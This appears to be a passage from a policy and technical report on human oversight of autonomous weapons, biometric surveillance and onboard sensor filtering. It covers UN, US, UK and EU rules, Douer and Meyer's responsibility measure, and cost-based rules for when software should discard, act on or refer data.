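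Most of this is compatible with what other states had said, since even Norway did not ask for constant control. The point about prior authorisation could matter more, because a self-protection function may use force against an object that nobody had in mind when the mission began, and on Türkiye's reading the earlier approval covers it. Russia went further a few days later, telling the preparatory meeting that states themselves should decide the forms and methods of control.

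### Two more years

By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them belonged to the convention and made up a majority of its members, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot impose a negotiation. Anews reported that when the review conference met in November 2026, states agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will develop the text and recommend what legal force it should have, which could be that of a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding instrument was still possible.

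The ICRC regretted the result, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. During the conference, its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) still used the older phrase, urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The phrase is still used in the debate, though it no longer appears in the text that states are developing. For now, existing humanitarian law binds armed forces, and most of the detail about operators comes from national policy.

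### American and British military policy

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it does not require a person in the loop. American officials have described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the mission.

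The directive is more exact about engineering. Weapons must complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek further input from the operator. Trained operators must have an interface they can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review, and so are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The UN Chair draws a similar distinction between a specific group and a class. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms.

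Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, covers AI across defence, so it applies to unarmed surveillance drones. The directive puts into practice the ministry's earlier ethical principles, which include human responsibility, understanding and reliability, and makes senior officers answerable for applying them throughout a system's life. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is close to the UN's wording of July 2024. JSP 936 is better on who must assess a system's risks than on what an individual operator needs while on duty. But it can apply to the people who choose the training data and thresholds, whereas a rule covering only the decision to fire would not.

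### The European Union's AI Act

Civilian law in Europe describes the overseer in more detail. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by face, by comparison with a database). Providers have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
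- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these duties cover much of the six conditions, but they do not include time, unless one treats it as implied by the requirement that oversight be effective. An operator with two seconds per alert could have every listed power but too little time to use any of them.

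As an extra safeguard in remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. They may belong to the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. EU or national law can remove this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or detention, so the exception removes much of the protection.

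The word "separately" matters most here. If an operator marks a match as correct and then sends it to a colleague, the colleague learns the operator's opinion along with the picture. Two people who each see only the images provide a better check, although the Act does not require this.

Article 5 restricts the use of such systems before any match occurs. Police may identify people in real time in public places only when strictly necessary to find particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the practice. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police may begin first and apply within 24 hours. No decision with an adverse legal effect may rest solely on the system's output. The Act thus requires a human decision from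 outside the organisation that wants to use the system, whereas military rules usually rely on the chain of command at this point.

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including biometric ones, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, Article 14 is a design target rather than an enforceable duty.

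The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act covers a drone built for a navy if a police force borrows it.

### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, people can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

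Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities are meant to stop organisations from avoiding the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every result. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person exercising it must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This last requirement is difficult to meet with onboard processing if the device has already deleted some of the data.

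In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody might be answerable under Article 22, since SCHUFA would not be making a decision and the bank's decision would not be automated.

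The court's reasoning fits sensor systems rather well, because an alert also rests on a score and a person then decides what to do about it. If officers nearly always stop the people whom the software matches, the match may be the real decision. The court gave no percentage, so it is unclear how often officers would have to follow the software for the match to count as the decision.

Police work generally falls under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on people or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The SCHUFA ruling concerned the GDPR, but a court could extend its reasoning to Article 11, whose wording is similar.

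Britain rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour), and ministers can make regulations about particular cases. The Act makes explicit that a nominal reviewer is not enough. But profiling is the main factor it gives for deciding what is "meaningful", and matching a face to a photograph is not obviously profiling. The Act also made British law more permissive by allowing most significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place, while keeping tighter limits for sensitive data.

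### What must the person know, be able to do, and when?

| Rules | Must know | Must be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN text of December 2025 | The weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects | Assess the law and limit the operation; deactivate the weapon, unless it can disable itself | Before activation, and later as the context requires |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The system's status and procedures | Exercise "appropriate" judgement; turn functions on and off | No fixed moment |
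| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capabilities and limits, and what its output means | Override an output; stop the system | During use; for a biometric match, before anyone acts |
| GDPR and Law Enforcement Directive | Relevant data, according to the GDPR guidelines | Change the decision | Before it takes effect, or on review where the law allows automation |
| UK Act of 2025 | Unspecified | Take a meaningful part in the decision | While someone is taking it, or on review |

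Under military rules, a commander should understand the place and the likely effects as well as the machine. Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals mainly with the machine and its output. The difference is partly reasonable, because an operator who checks a face needs relatively little knowledge of the surroundings. But it leaves a gap for surveillance of open areas, where something just outside the picture, such as an upturned dinghy, can change the meaning of an alert.

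Civilian law usually requires a human decision before a system's output has consequences, and often allows an appeal afterwards. Military texts allow the last human judgement to come before the weapon has found anything, even though a strike cannot be appealed. Speed explains much of this difference, as Singapore's example shows, but not why a slow weapon should have the same latitude, which was roughly Norway's complaint.

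### The station camera

British Transport Police's cameras come under British law. As written, the human checks in the force's policy amount to meaningful involvement. In practice, that depends on whether officers can and do decline to act, which the policy alone cannot show.

At a station in the EU, the same deployment would need approval from a judge or independent authority, whereas the British policy lets a superintendent approve it. Each search would have to serve one of the permitted purposes, which would limit whom police could put on the watchlist. From December 2027, two people would also have to confirm a match separately, unless the law had removed that requirement.

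The two-person rule would have helped Shaun Thompson. The officers who stopped him doubted the match and could not honestly have confirmed it, so they could not have used it as a reason to make him prove his identity. Data protection law would have helped him less, because a rule against solely automated decisions does little for someone whom officers question despite their doubts.

### The patrol drone

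The rules that apply to the unarmed drone on the coast depend on who flies it and why. The UN text and the American directive do not cover it while it is not connected to a weapon. JSP 936 would apply if the Ministry of Defence operated it. The AI Act applies if an EU country's coastguard uses it. Looking for boats is not in itself a high-risk use under the Act, but detecting people for border control is. A drone that looks for people in boats might therefore fall under Article 14 when the border service uses it but not when the rescue service does, even if the camera, software and operator are the same. If a navy connects it to an armed vessel that can select and attack targets on its own, the drone may become part of an autonomous weapon system.

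None of these rules clearly covers a boat that scores just below the detection threshold. Nobody uses force against the boat or makes a decision about an identifiable person, and Article 14's power to override an output is of little use to an operator who sees no alert. The provider of a high-risk system must still test its accuracy and explain its limits, and the UN text calls for testing of weapons. Those duties might lead someone to discover that the software misses drifting boats, but they do not require a person to check what it discarded on a particular night.

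## Measuring how much of a decision is the operator's own

European and British law include tests of whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision, but neither specifies how large that part has to be. Douer and Meyer (2018), of Tel Aviv University, propose a way to measure it in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They estimate what share of the variation in a system's actions comes from the person alone, once everything the machine contributed is known. The final version appeared in a journal in 2020.

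The number measures causal responsibility, which is how much someone's actions affect the result. Douer and Meyer distinguish this from role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives someone, and from legal and moral responsibility. An operator can be required to approve every alert and still have almost no effect on what happens.

### Entropy and the formula

The model takes its arithmetic from information theory, where entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero because the toss reveals nothing. A bent coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.47 bits. The general formula multiplies the probability of each result by its logarithm and adds up:

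H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average for someone who already knows Y.

Douer and Meyer divide the work of a system into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Their measure of the human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

where Z is the action that the whole system carries out and the Y terms are the machine's measurements, its analysis and its own choice of action. The top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the machine did. The model attributes that remainder to the person. If the machine has only two possible outputs and the operator has the last word, the formula shrinks to H(X|Y) / H(X), where X is the operator's choice and Y is the machine's output.

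Suppose the software on a patrol drone labels half the objects it finds "boat" and the other half "not a boat". The operator sees all of them and goes along with the label 90 per cent of the time, whichever label it is. The operator's choices also split evenly, so they carry 1 bit. For someone who knows the label, predicting the choice is like predicting the bent coin, so 0.47 bits remain. The operator's share is 47 per cent. Other habits give other shares:

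| What the operator does | Share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the label | 0% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% |
| Follows the label 99% of the time | 8% |
| Follows the label 90% of the time | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% |

The operator's share of a decision measures independence from the machine, regardless of whether the operator is right. An operator who disagrees with the machine in one case out of ten has a share of nearly half, so the share is not the percentage of cases in which the operator overrules the machine. An operator who decides by tossing a coin has a full share, because the machine's label doesn't help predict the toss.

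### Independence and good judgement

The full model handles this problem by calculating what a good operator would do. It uses signal detection theory, which describes any observer, human or machine, by a threshold and a sensitivity. Sensitivity is the distance between the average reading for real targets and the average reading for everything else, measured in standard deviations. With the threshold midway between the two averages, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 catches 69 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 31 per cent of the rest. At a sensitivity of 2.3, the figures are 87 and 13 per cent.

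A sensible operator takes the machine's output as a hint, accepting weaker evidence of a target when the machine has flagged one and demanding stronger evidence when it hasn't. From the two sensitivities, the thresholds and the frequency of targets, the model calculates how often such an operator would agree with the machine, and so the theoretical share. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

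- The readings for targets and for other objects follow bell curves of equal width.
- The operator and the designers attach the same values to hits, misses and false alarms.
- Those values do not change with the machine's output.
- The operator and the machine draw on uncorrelated information, for example a picture and a radar echo.
- The operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is in general.
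- Nobody's performance drifts through learning or fatigue, and time plays no role.

The theoretical share serves as a benchmark for real operators. An operator who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100 per cent, which is easy to distinguish from a benchmark of 12 per cent but hard to distinguish from one of 87 per cent. The benchmark alone therefore cannot establish that an operator is using good judgement.

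Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore score independence and quality separately for a single past event. In their example, a machine flags a signal, and on that evidence alone the probability of a real signal is 72 per cent. The operator's own observation would put it at 1 per cent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent. This is much closer to the operator's figure than to the machine's, and by their distance measure 79 per cent of the information behind the decision came from the operator.

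The operator rejects the signal, which turns out to be real. A miss loses 20 points, a false acceptance loses 10 and any correct answer gains 10. The signal had an 8 per cent probability of being real, so the expected value was 7.6 points for rejecting it and −8.4 for accepting it. The operator therefore gets the maximum "reasonability" score of 1, despite being wrong.

Separating the two scores is an improvement, but the reasonability score depends on the units of the payoffs because it compares exponentials of the expected values. Accepting the signal would have scored almost zero, but dividing all the payoffs by ten, which changes nobody's preferences, would have raised its score to 0.20. Someone also has to decide how many points to deduct for a missed dinghy.

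### What people did in the laboratory

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model in two experiments with students. Each participant played a factory inspector who accepted or rejected items according to the height of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items made up 40 per cent and tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of good items. A small square turned red or green to show the machine's classification. Participants earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They did 100 trials with each of two machines, the first 50 mainly for practice, and then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

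The first experiment had 60 participants. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart (a sensitivity of 1) and half saw easier ones (2.3). Everyone worked with a weak machine and a strong one, whose sensitivities were also 1 and 2.3. In the second experiment, 30 participants saw the hard rectangles and worked with two strong machines. One had a very cautious threshold, so it flagged 99.6 per cent of defective items but also 65 per cent of good ones.

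| Experiment | Operator | Machine | Theoretical share | Measured share | Self-rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the order of the conditions almost correctly. Across the six averages, the correlation was 0.98 between theoretical and measured shares and 0.94 between measured shares and self-ratings. But six averages are few, and predictions can correlate highly with measurements and still have large errors. For weak operators with a strong machine, the measured share of the decision was about 45 per cent, while the predicted share was 12 per cent.

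In the first experiment, those operators had a combined sensitivity of 2.0 with the strong machine, while the machine alone had 2.3. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute the operators' excessive reliance on their own judgement to overconfidence. The result is a problem for the view that a larger human share in a decision is better in itself.

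The self-ratings are more encouraging, since participants seemed to know roughly how much they were contributing. But they apparently judged this mainly from how good the machine seemed, and less from what they had contributed. They were also mostly engineering students who learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a surveillance operator who dismisses a boat may never learn whether that was the right decision.

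Outside observers have more trouble judging how much of a decision is the operator's own. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, ran a similar task with 30 pairs of students, one working and one watching. The two gave broadly similar ratings, but the observers gave too little weight to the machine's abilities when judging the worker's share, while the workers tended to attribute bad results to the machine more than to their own limits. Douer, Redlich and Meyer, in *Operator responsibility for outcomes*, applied the model to a common fault in a dairy's control room and compared the operators' calculated share of responsibility with staff opinions. Managers held the operators more responsible than the calculation justified.

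### When the machine sees much better than the operator

In the 2018 paper's main example, a weapon classifies objects and an operator decides whether each engagement goes ahead. One object in five is a real target. The operator's share of the decision falls below 20 per cent if the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero if it is more than triple. The operator still has full authority to refuse, but a rational person who knows that the machine is far more accurate will almost never have good enough reason to.

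Changing the approval procedure does not increase the operator's share of the decision. In the model, an operator in the loop can have the same share as an operator on the loop, because the same person weighs the same information and only the effort of pressing a button differs. This result depends on leaving out time, a large omission for a weapon that may fire before the operator has finished looking.

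A high operator's share isn't necessarily a good sign, since worse software can raise it. When operator and machine are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little useful information.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They expect that operators who contribute almost nothing will lose motivation or interfere too much. They think organisations will have to choose between running systems without an operator and limiting automation, because a compromise between the two tends to result in operators who are there only to satisfy a regulator.

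The choice is probably less stark than that. In the model, giving the operator information or an ability that the machine lacks would also raise the operator's share, without making the machine worse. An operator who can hear a distress call on the radio, or see beyond the edge of the cropped picture, has a reason to disagree with the software. The operator may also judge something that the software doesn't assess, such as whether the people in a boat are in trouble.

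The operator's share of a decision also rises when the operator and the machine have different priorities. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. A coastguard that is especially worried about missing a dinghy would have good reason to rely less on software whose supplier mainly wanted to avoid false alarms.

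When sensor data is processed on board, the operator on shore usually sees a crop from the same camera that the software used. The operator's information is then closely correlated with the machine's, which violates the model's assumption. The theoretical share is probably too high in these cases, because the operator's second look adds less information than calculated.

### Objections to the measure

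Horowitz and Scharre's button-presser has a share of zero because the light fully determines each press. An older measure by Chockler and Halpern, which Douer and Meyer discuss, sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person's action decisive. The press was already decisive because no weapon would have fired without it, so N is zero and the operator's responsibility is 1, the maximum.

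Douer and Meyer set the older measure aside because it applies to one known sequence of events, while a designer needs an average over many possible ones. That is a fair reason for a designer, but the older measure takes into account that the operator could have refused, and theirs does not. Their share reflects how much an operator uses the power to refuse, so an operator who never uses it gets the same share as one who never had it.

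According to a summary by CETE-P, a technology ethics centre in Prague, the philosopher Vierkant argued in a November 2025 talk that holding people morally responsible takes more than identifying who contributed causally. It also depends on their capacity to take up moral challenges. Douer and Meyer could accept this, because they claim only that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. On that reading, a share near zero warns that the operator may lack meaningful control, but a share of 60 per cent does not show that the operator acted well. Even their claim is open to dispute, because under the tracing condition a person can be responsible for an outcome through a choice made long before it.

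The model has no good way to count such earlier choices. It divides the outcome between an operator and a machine, and counts whatever engineers and commanders decided beforehand as part of the machine's share. This is hard to fix mathematically, because a threshold that stays at 0.50 all year has an entropy of zero. The person who chose it therefore gets no share, even if the threshold determines which boats the system reports. Douer and Meyer set out to measure only the operator's part, however, and a low figure can prompt an investigator to look at the people who built and configured the machine.

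A different kind of measure could include the people who configure the system. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines an action as a change to the policy by which a system makes decisions, and scores blame by comparing the action with an alternative, allowing for the expected cost of each. Choosing a threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.40 could count as such an action. To use this measure, someone has to decide which alternatives were realistic.

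The measure does not distinguish an operator who independently agrees with the machine from one who copies it. An operator who studies every picture without looking at the label, and always reaches the same correct answer as an excellent machine, scores zero. So does a colleague who copies the labels. Douer and Meyer respond that they measure a unique contribution, and in both cases the results would have been the same without the operator. That is true as long as the machine is right. The two operators' logs would look the same during that time, but if the machine failed, the first operator would notice and the second would not.

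The share also does not account for what is at stake in each case. If the labels split evenly and the operator overrules one in a thousand, the share is about 1 per cent, even if overruling that one label saves a fishing crew. Because the model leaves out time, an operator with two seconds to decide has the same theoretical share as one with two minutes. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2024) addresses part of this with a version of the model for decisions whose circumstances change as they unfold.

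A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of, as *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) points out for research papers written with AI. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) measures the information that a text shares with the person's input, whereas Douer and Meyer measure the information left in the outcome once the machine's part is known. For the drone operator who follows the label 90 per cent of the time, the shared-information approach would give 100 per cent instead of 47, because the outcome always matches the operator's choice.

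### What a buyer or regulator could test

A buyer could use the model before signing a contract. The supplier runs recorded scenes through the software, and trained operators judge the same scenes without it. The sensitivities of the software and the operators then give a theoretical share. The buyer can compare this share across designs, such as one that shows the operator only the software's crop and one that adds a radar display. Douer and Meyer find that the ratio of the two sensitivities often narrows the share to a limited range, so imprecise inputs are less of a problem.

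During a trial, the buyer can compare the measured share with the theoretical one. A measured share far above the theoretical one suggests that operators are overruling a machine that is better than they are, as the weak participants did in the laboratory, while one far below it suggests that they are copying the machine more than they should. Fatigue breaks the model's assumptions, so the buyer should calculate the share separately for the beginning and end of a shift.

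The result depends heavily on what the log records. When an operator rejects only the alerts with low confidence scores, the decisions look independent of the system if the log records only that there was an alert, but not if it also records the score, as the general formula requires.

Objects below the detection threshold matter even more. The weapon in the model lets the operator engage objects that the machine has dismissed, which a drone operator usually cannot do. Suppose the software raises an alert for one object in ten, the operator acts on 90 per cent of the alerts and nothing happens about the rest. The operator's share of the decision is 11 per cent across all objects. It rises to 100 per cent if only the alerts are counted, because the machine's output is then always the same and doesn't help predict the operator's choice. A supplier who wanted to report a higher share would therefore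 count only the alerts.

A contract shouldn't set a minimum human share, because operators could reach it without judging any better, as they could with a minimum rejection rate. The measure's most promising use for a regulator is when the share, counted over all objects, is near zero. A share that low is good evidence that the recipient of a score "draws strongly" on it, which is the test in the SCHUFA case. The regulator could then presume that the machine is deciding, and leave it to the organisation to show that its operators depart from the machine's output when it is wrong.

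## What the onboard software discards, acts on or refers to a person

Counting only the alerts exaggerates an operator's share of the decisions, because it leaves out everything that the software dealt with alone.

Onboard software can discard a piece of data, act on it (by turning the camera, for example) or refer it to a person if the case is uncertain. The operator sees every referral, and people often notice a wrong action because its effects are visible. But nobody reviews discarded data unless someone has arranged for it.

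### Boats that nobody sees

Suppose a patrol drone's software cuts the pictures from one flight into 10,000 tiles, and 20 of the tiles show a boat that the coastguard would want to know about. Suppose also that the software detects 90 per cent of those boats and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. It sends 18 tiles with boats and about 100 without, or 118 in all. It discards the remaining 9,882, two of which show a boat.

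A supplier could truthfully report any of three figures for this flight. The software sorted 99 per cent of the tiles correctly, 99.98 per cent of the tiles it discarded had no boat of interest, and it missed one boat in ten. The first two figures are high mainly because boats are rare. Software that discarded every tile would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. The coastguard needs the miss rate, which is hard to measure on real patrols because it requires finding out about boats that nobody saw.

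To look for missed boats, the drone could also send 100 discarded tiles, chosen at random. That nearly doubles what it transmits, and the sample has only about a 2 per cent chance of including either missed boat, so finding none is very weak evidence that the software missed nothing. If every flight were like this one, the coastguard would need about 34 flights for an even chance of finding a single miss, and about 150 for a 95 per cent chance. It would need roughly 500 to find ten misses, about the fewest that would support an estimate of the miss rate, and by then the season, and probably the software, will have changed.

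Checking the discarded tiles with the highest scores can improve the chance of finding a missed boat. If one of the two missed boats is among the top 500, a random check of 100 of those tiles has a 20 per cent chance of finding it. But this check can't find a boat whose tile scored close to zero, such as an upturned dinghy. A sensible sample would include some tiles from just below the threshold and some from the rest of the discarded tiles.

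### A cloud filter in orbit

Φ-sat-1, a small satellite that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in September 2020, carried a neural network for discarding cloudy images. *CloudScout* (2020) describes the network and its requirements. The network labelled an image cloudy if clouds covered at least 70 per cent of it, and the satellite was to transmit only the other images. The network had to be at least 85 per cent accurate, with at most 1.2 per cent false positives, meaning usable images that the satellite would discard because the network had labelled them cloudy.

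To stay under that limit, the developers doubled the penalty for discarding a clear image when they trained the network. As a result, the network kept more cloudy images and discarded fewer clear ones. Before launch, it reached 92 per cent accuracy with 1 per cent false positives on images adapted from another satellite, Sentinel-2.

The developers express the 1 per cent target as a share of the whole dataset. If only a third of the images were clear, the software could meet that target and still lose 3 per cent of the clear ones.

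The developers also tested the network on 24 images chosen to be difficult, showing snowy mountains or salt lakes, and it got eight wrong. In one, it misclassified ice as part of the cloud. Another was about 65 per cent cloudy, an understandable mistake so close to the cut-off. Most of the errors kept a cloudy image rather than discarding a clear one, as the doubled penalty was meant to ensure.

The software can discard useful data even when it labels an image correctly. An image that is 75 per cent cloud is a quarter clear, and a ship may be in that quarter. *CloudScout* acknowledges that a yes-or-no answer leads to a "complete loss of data" for any image labelled cloudy, and prevents anyone on the ground from using other images to reconstruct the hidden parts. It proposed a network that marks the cloudy parts of each image, so that the satellite could blank them out and send the rest. *The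 Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) describes such a network. According to ESA's *Cloud mask from ɸ-sat-1* (2020), the satellite filtered its data and sent down only the usable part.

### Limiting the loss

The most thorough remedy is to keep the raw data. According to AIwire (2020), Φ-sat-1 at first saved every image with the network's classification of it, and researchers on the ground checked the classifications. This check covers every image the network would discard, but the system saves no bandwidth while the check continues.

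ESA's next satellite in the series, Φsat-2, launched in August 2024 with six onboard applications, including one that detects ships. Albani, Melega and Longepe (2026), in *The ESA Φsat-2 mission*, explain that its cloud detector sets the order in which images are transmitted. The satellite sends down the raw data as well as the applications' results. According to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images*, the original plan was to transmit only the results, but during commissioning the team decided to give users the images too. Transmitting the images is manageable for a satellite that takes about 12 a day. On a busier satellite, images ranked last might never be sent, which would have the same effect as discarding them.

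Keeping raw data is easier on a drone, because someone can copy its storage when it returns. By then a boat the software missed may have sunk, so the data mainly helps investigators and the engineers who improve the software. With street cameras, keeping raw data also conflicts with the practice of deleting unmatched faces immediately.

Sampling during the flight takes fewer resources but can take a long time to reveal even a serious fault. If the drone's software stopped detecting boats, a random check of 100 discarded tiles would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including a boat. A quicker method is for the coastguard to sail its own dinghies through the search area and count the alerts, much as British Transport Police send staff past their cameras. This measures the miss rate for those dinghies in that weather, but the rate may differ for other boats or conditions.

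The drone can also send the eight tiles around each alert, for a total of at most 1,062 tiles, or about a tenth of the flight's tiles. The operator would then see an upturned dinghy that the software had missed if it was next to a detected boat, but would still not see a missed boat that was alone.

Even with these measures, someone has to choose the detection threshold, and so decide how many boats the coastguard is prepared to miss. The organisation can require a named person to approve the threshold. That person should see its consequences as well as the number. For example, the present threshold might find 18 boats in 20 with 100 false alarms per flight, while a lower one would find 19 with 300. The Φ-sat-1 team similarly wrote down the largest loss of clear images it would accept.

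Approval can also lapse without anyone noticing. The central software in a SAPIENT network, for example, can have a sensor change its threshold. If a person approved a threshold of 0.50 and the software raises it to 0.65, no one has approved the new setting, so the approval should state a permitted range. The people who read the alerts should also have a say in the approval. Schaffner quotes the intelligence scholar Lowenthal's view that analysts' expertise should be "an integral part of collection sorting". When software sorts the data in flight, analysts can contribute that expertise only beforehand, through the settings.

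For a drone that lands every day, retaining the discarded tiles is probably the most useful measure because it makes the others easier. Staff can sample thousands of tiles after the flight without using the radio link. A larger model on the ground could also check all 9,882 discarded tiles and flag for staff those it classifies differently from the onboard software, although the two models may miss the same boats.

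### When the software should ask

Engineers' standard rule for which cases to refer goes back to a paper that C. K. Chow published in 1970. The software estimates the probability of each possible answer and refers the case if its best guess is too likely to be wrong.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule out for two answers. Let p be the probability that a tile shows a boat of interest. Suppose every error costs 1 and every referral costs c. The software then answers:

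- "boat" if p > 1 − c;
- "no boat" if p < c;
- neither, and refers the tile, if p lies between c and 1 − c.

If c is 0.2, the software refers every case where the probability of a boat is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.7, its best guess is "boat", which would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so guessing has an average penalty of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for a referral. If c were above 0.5, the software would never refer a case, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time. The penalty for a referral can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a coastguard could set a higher one for a referral that interrupts a rescue.

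In surveillance the two errors seldom cost the same. Suppose that a wrong action, such as sending out a patrol vessel for nothing, costs 100 points, that a missed boat costs 10, and that a referral costs 1 and goes to a reviewer who is always right. The software should choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost:

| Option | Expected cost | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
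| Discard | 10p | 0.5 | 5 | 9.95 |
| Act | 100(1 − p) | 95 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Refer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Discarding a tile has a lower expected loss than asking a reviewer when 10p is less than 1, so the software discards a tile if the probability p is below 0.1. Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when 100(1 − p) is less than 1, so it acts if p is above 0.99. It refers everything in between to the reviewer. Without a reviewer, it would switch from discarding to acting at about 0.91, so the reviewer prevents both wrong discards and wrong actions.

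On the drone's flight, about 15 per cent of the 118 tiles the software flagged show a boat of interest. At that probability, the software should refer a tile to a person. The average discarded tile has a 0.02 per cent chance of showing a boat, so the rule is to discard it. Missing the two boats incurs 20 penalty points in total, while reviewing every discarded tile would incur 9,882.

That result depends entirely on the penalty of 10 points for a missed boat. If the boat may be carrying people who will drown, the coastguard might set the penalty at 10,000. The software should then refer every tile with a probability above 0.0001, which the average discarded tile exceeds, and a person would have to look at nearly everything. Data about boats can't settle which penalty is right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that in practice people usually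 don't know what the penalties should be. A developer who sets a threshold without discussing them still implicitly chooses a penalty for a missed boat.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Chow's rule needs true probabilities, but a neural network's scores may not be true probabilities. Software is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 90 per cent of the tiles it scores at 0.9 should show a boat. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors and proposed separate thresholds for separate classes.

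A common cause of bad calibration is the mix of training examples. Developers often use equal numbers of each kind, as the *CloudScout* developers did with cloudy and clear images. Suppose a boat detector trained this way gives a tile a score of 0.995. If half of all tiles showed a boat, the odds that this one did would be 199 to 1. But at sea only one tile in 500 shows a boat, which reduces the probability to 29 per cent. Using the uncorrected score and the costs above, the software would act on the tile at an expected cost of about 71 points, when a referral would have cost 1. A developer can easily correct the score if the true proportion of tiles with boats is known, but that proportion changes with the weather, the season and the stretch of coast.

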